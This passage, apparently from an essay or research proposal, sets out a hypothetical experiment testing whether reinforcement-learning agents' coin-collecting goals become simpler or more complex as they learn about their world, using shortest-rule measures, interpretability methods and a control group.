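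The agents would then explore the world and learn to predict it, without any reward for coins. They might discover that coins come in two metals, or that a machine can make perfect copies of them. The researchers would test the agents' choices before and after this exploration. Some choices would be between familiar outcomes, such as three coins or five, and others would involve the discoveries, such as three original coins or five copies.

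For each agent, the researchers would look for the shortest rule that predicted its choices, using the same language for all of them. They would have to treat mistakes separately, because otherwise a clumsy agent would seem to have a much more complex goal than a skilful one, even if each agent's only goal was to get coins. If an agent picks the wrong option at random 10% of the time, recording which of 1,000 choices were wrong takes about 469 extra bits.

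The researchers would study the encoding with the methods that Mini, Sen Sharma and their colleagues used. They could look for the parts of the network that encode the goal, alter them, and transplant them into another context to check for the expected effect. If the encoding changed as agents learned but their choices between familiar outcomes didn't, only the representation of the old goal would have changed.

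The new choices would test the rival predictions. If Villarreal were right that knowledge makes goals more complex, we would expect more capable agents to add conditions, such as counting only original coins of one metal. If they tended to drop distinctions instead, that would support Ngo's argument. They might also settle the new questions in different ways, with no overall trend in either direction.

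A second set of agents could start with a complicated goal, such as arbitrary values for 50 kinds of object. With 16 possible values for each kind, the list would take 200 bits. If the more capable agents replaced the list with a simple rule and made different choices as a result, their goals would have become simpler. If they stored the list in a shorter code but kept making the same choices, only the encoding would have changed.

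Any change might also come from the extra training, which would adjust many of the same numbers that encoded the agents' goal while they learned about the world, and could make them forget part of it. To check this, the researchers could train a control group for just as long in a world with nothing new to discover. If the control group's choices changed as much as the other agents' choices, the researchers couldn't attribute the change to new knowledge.
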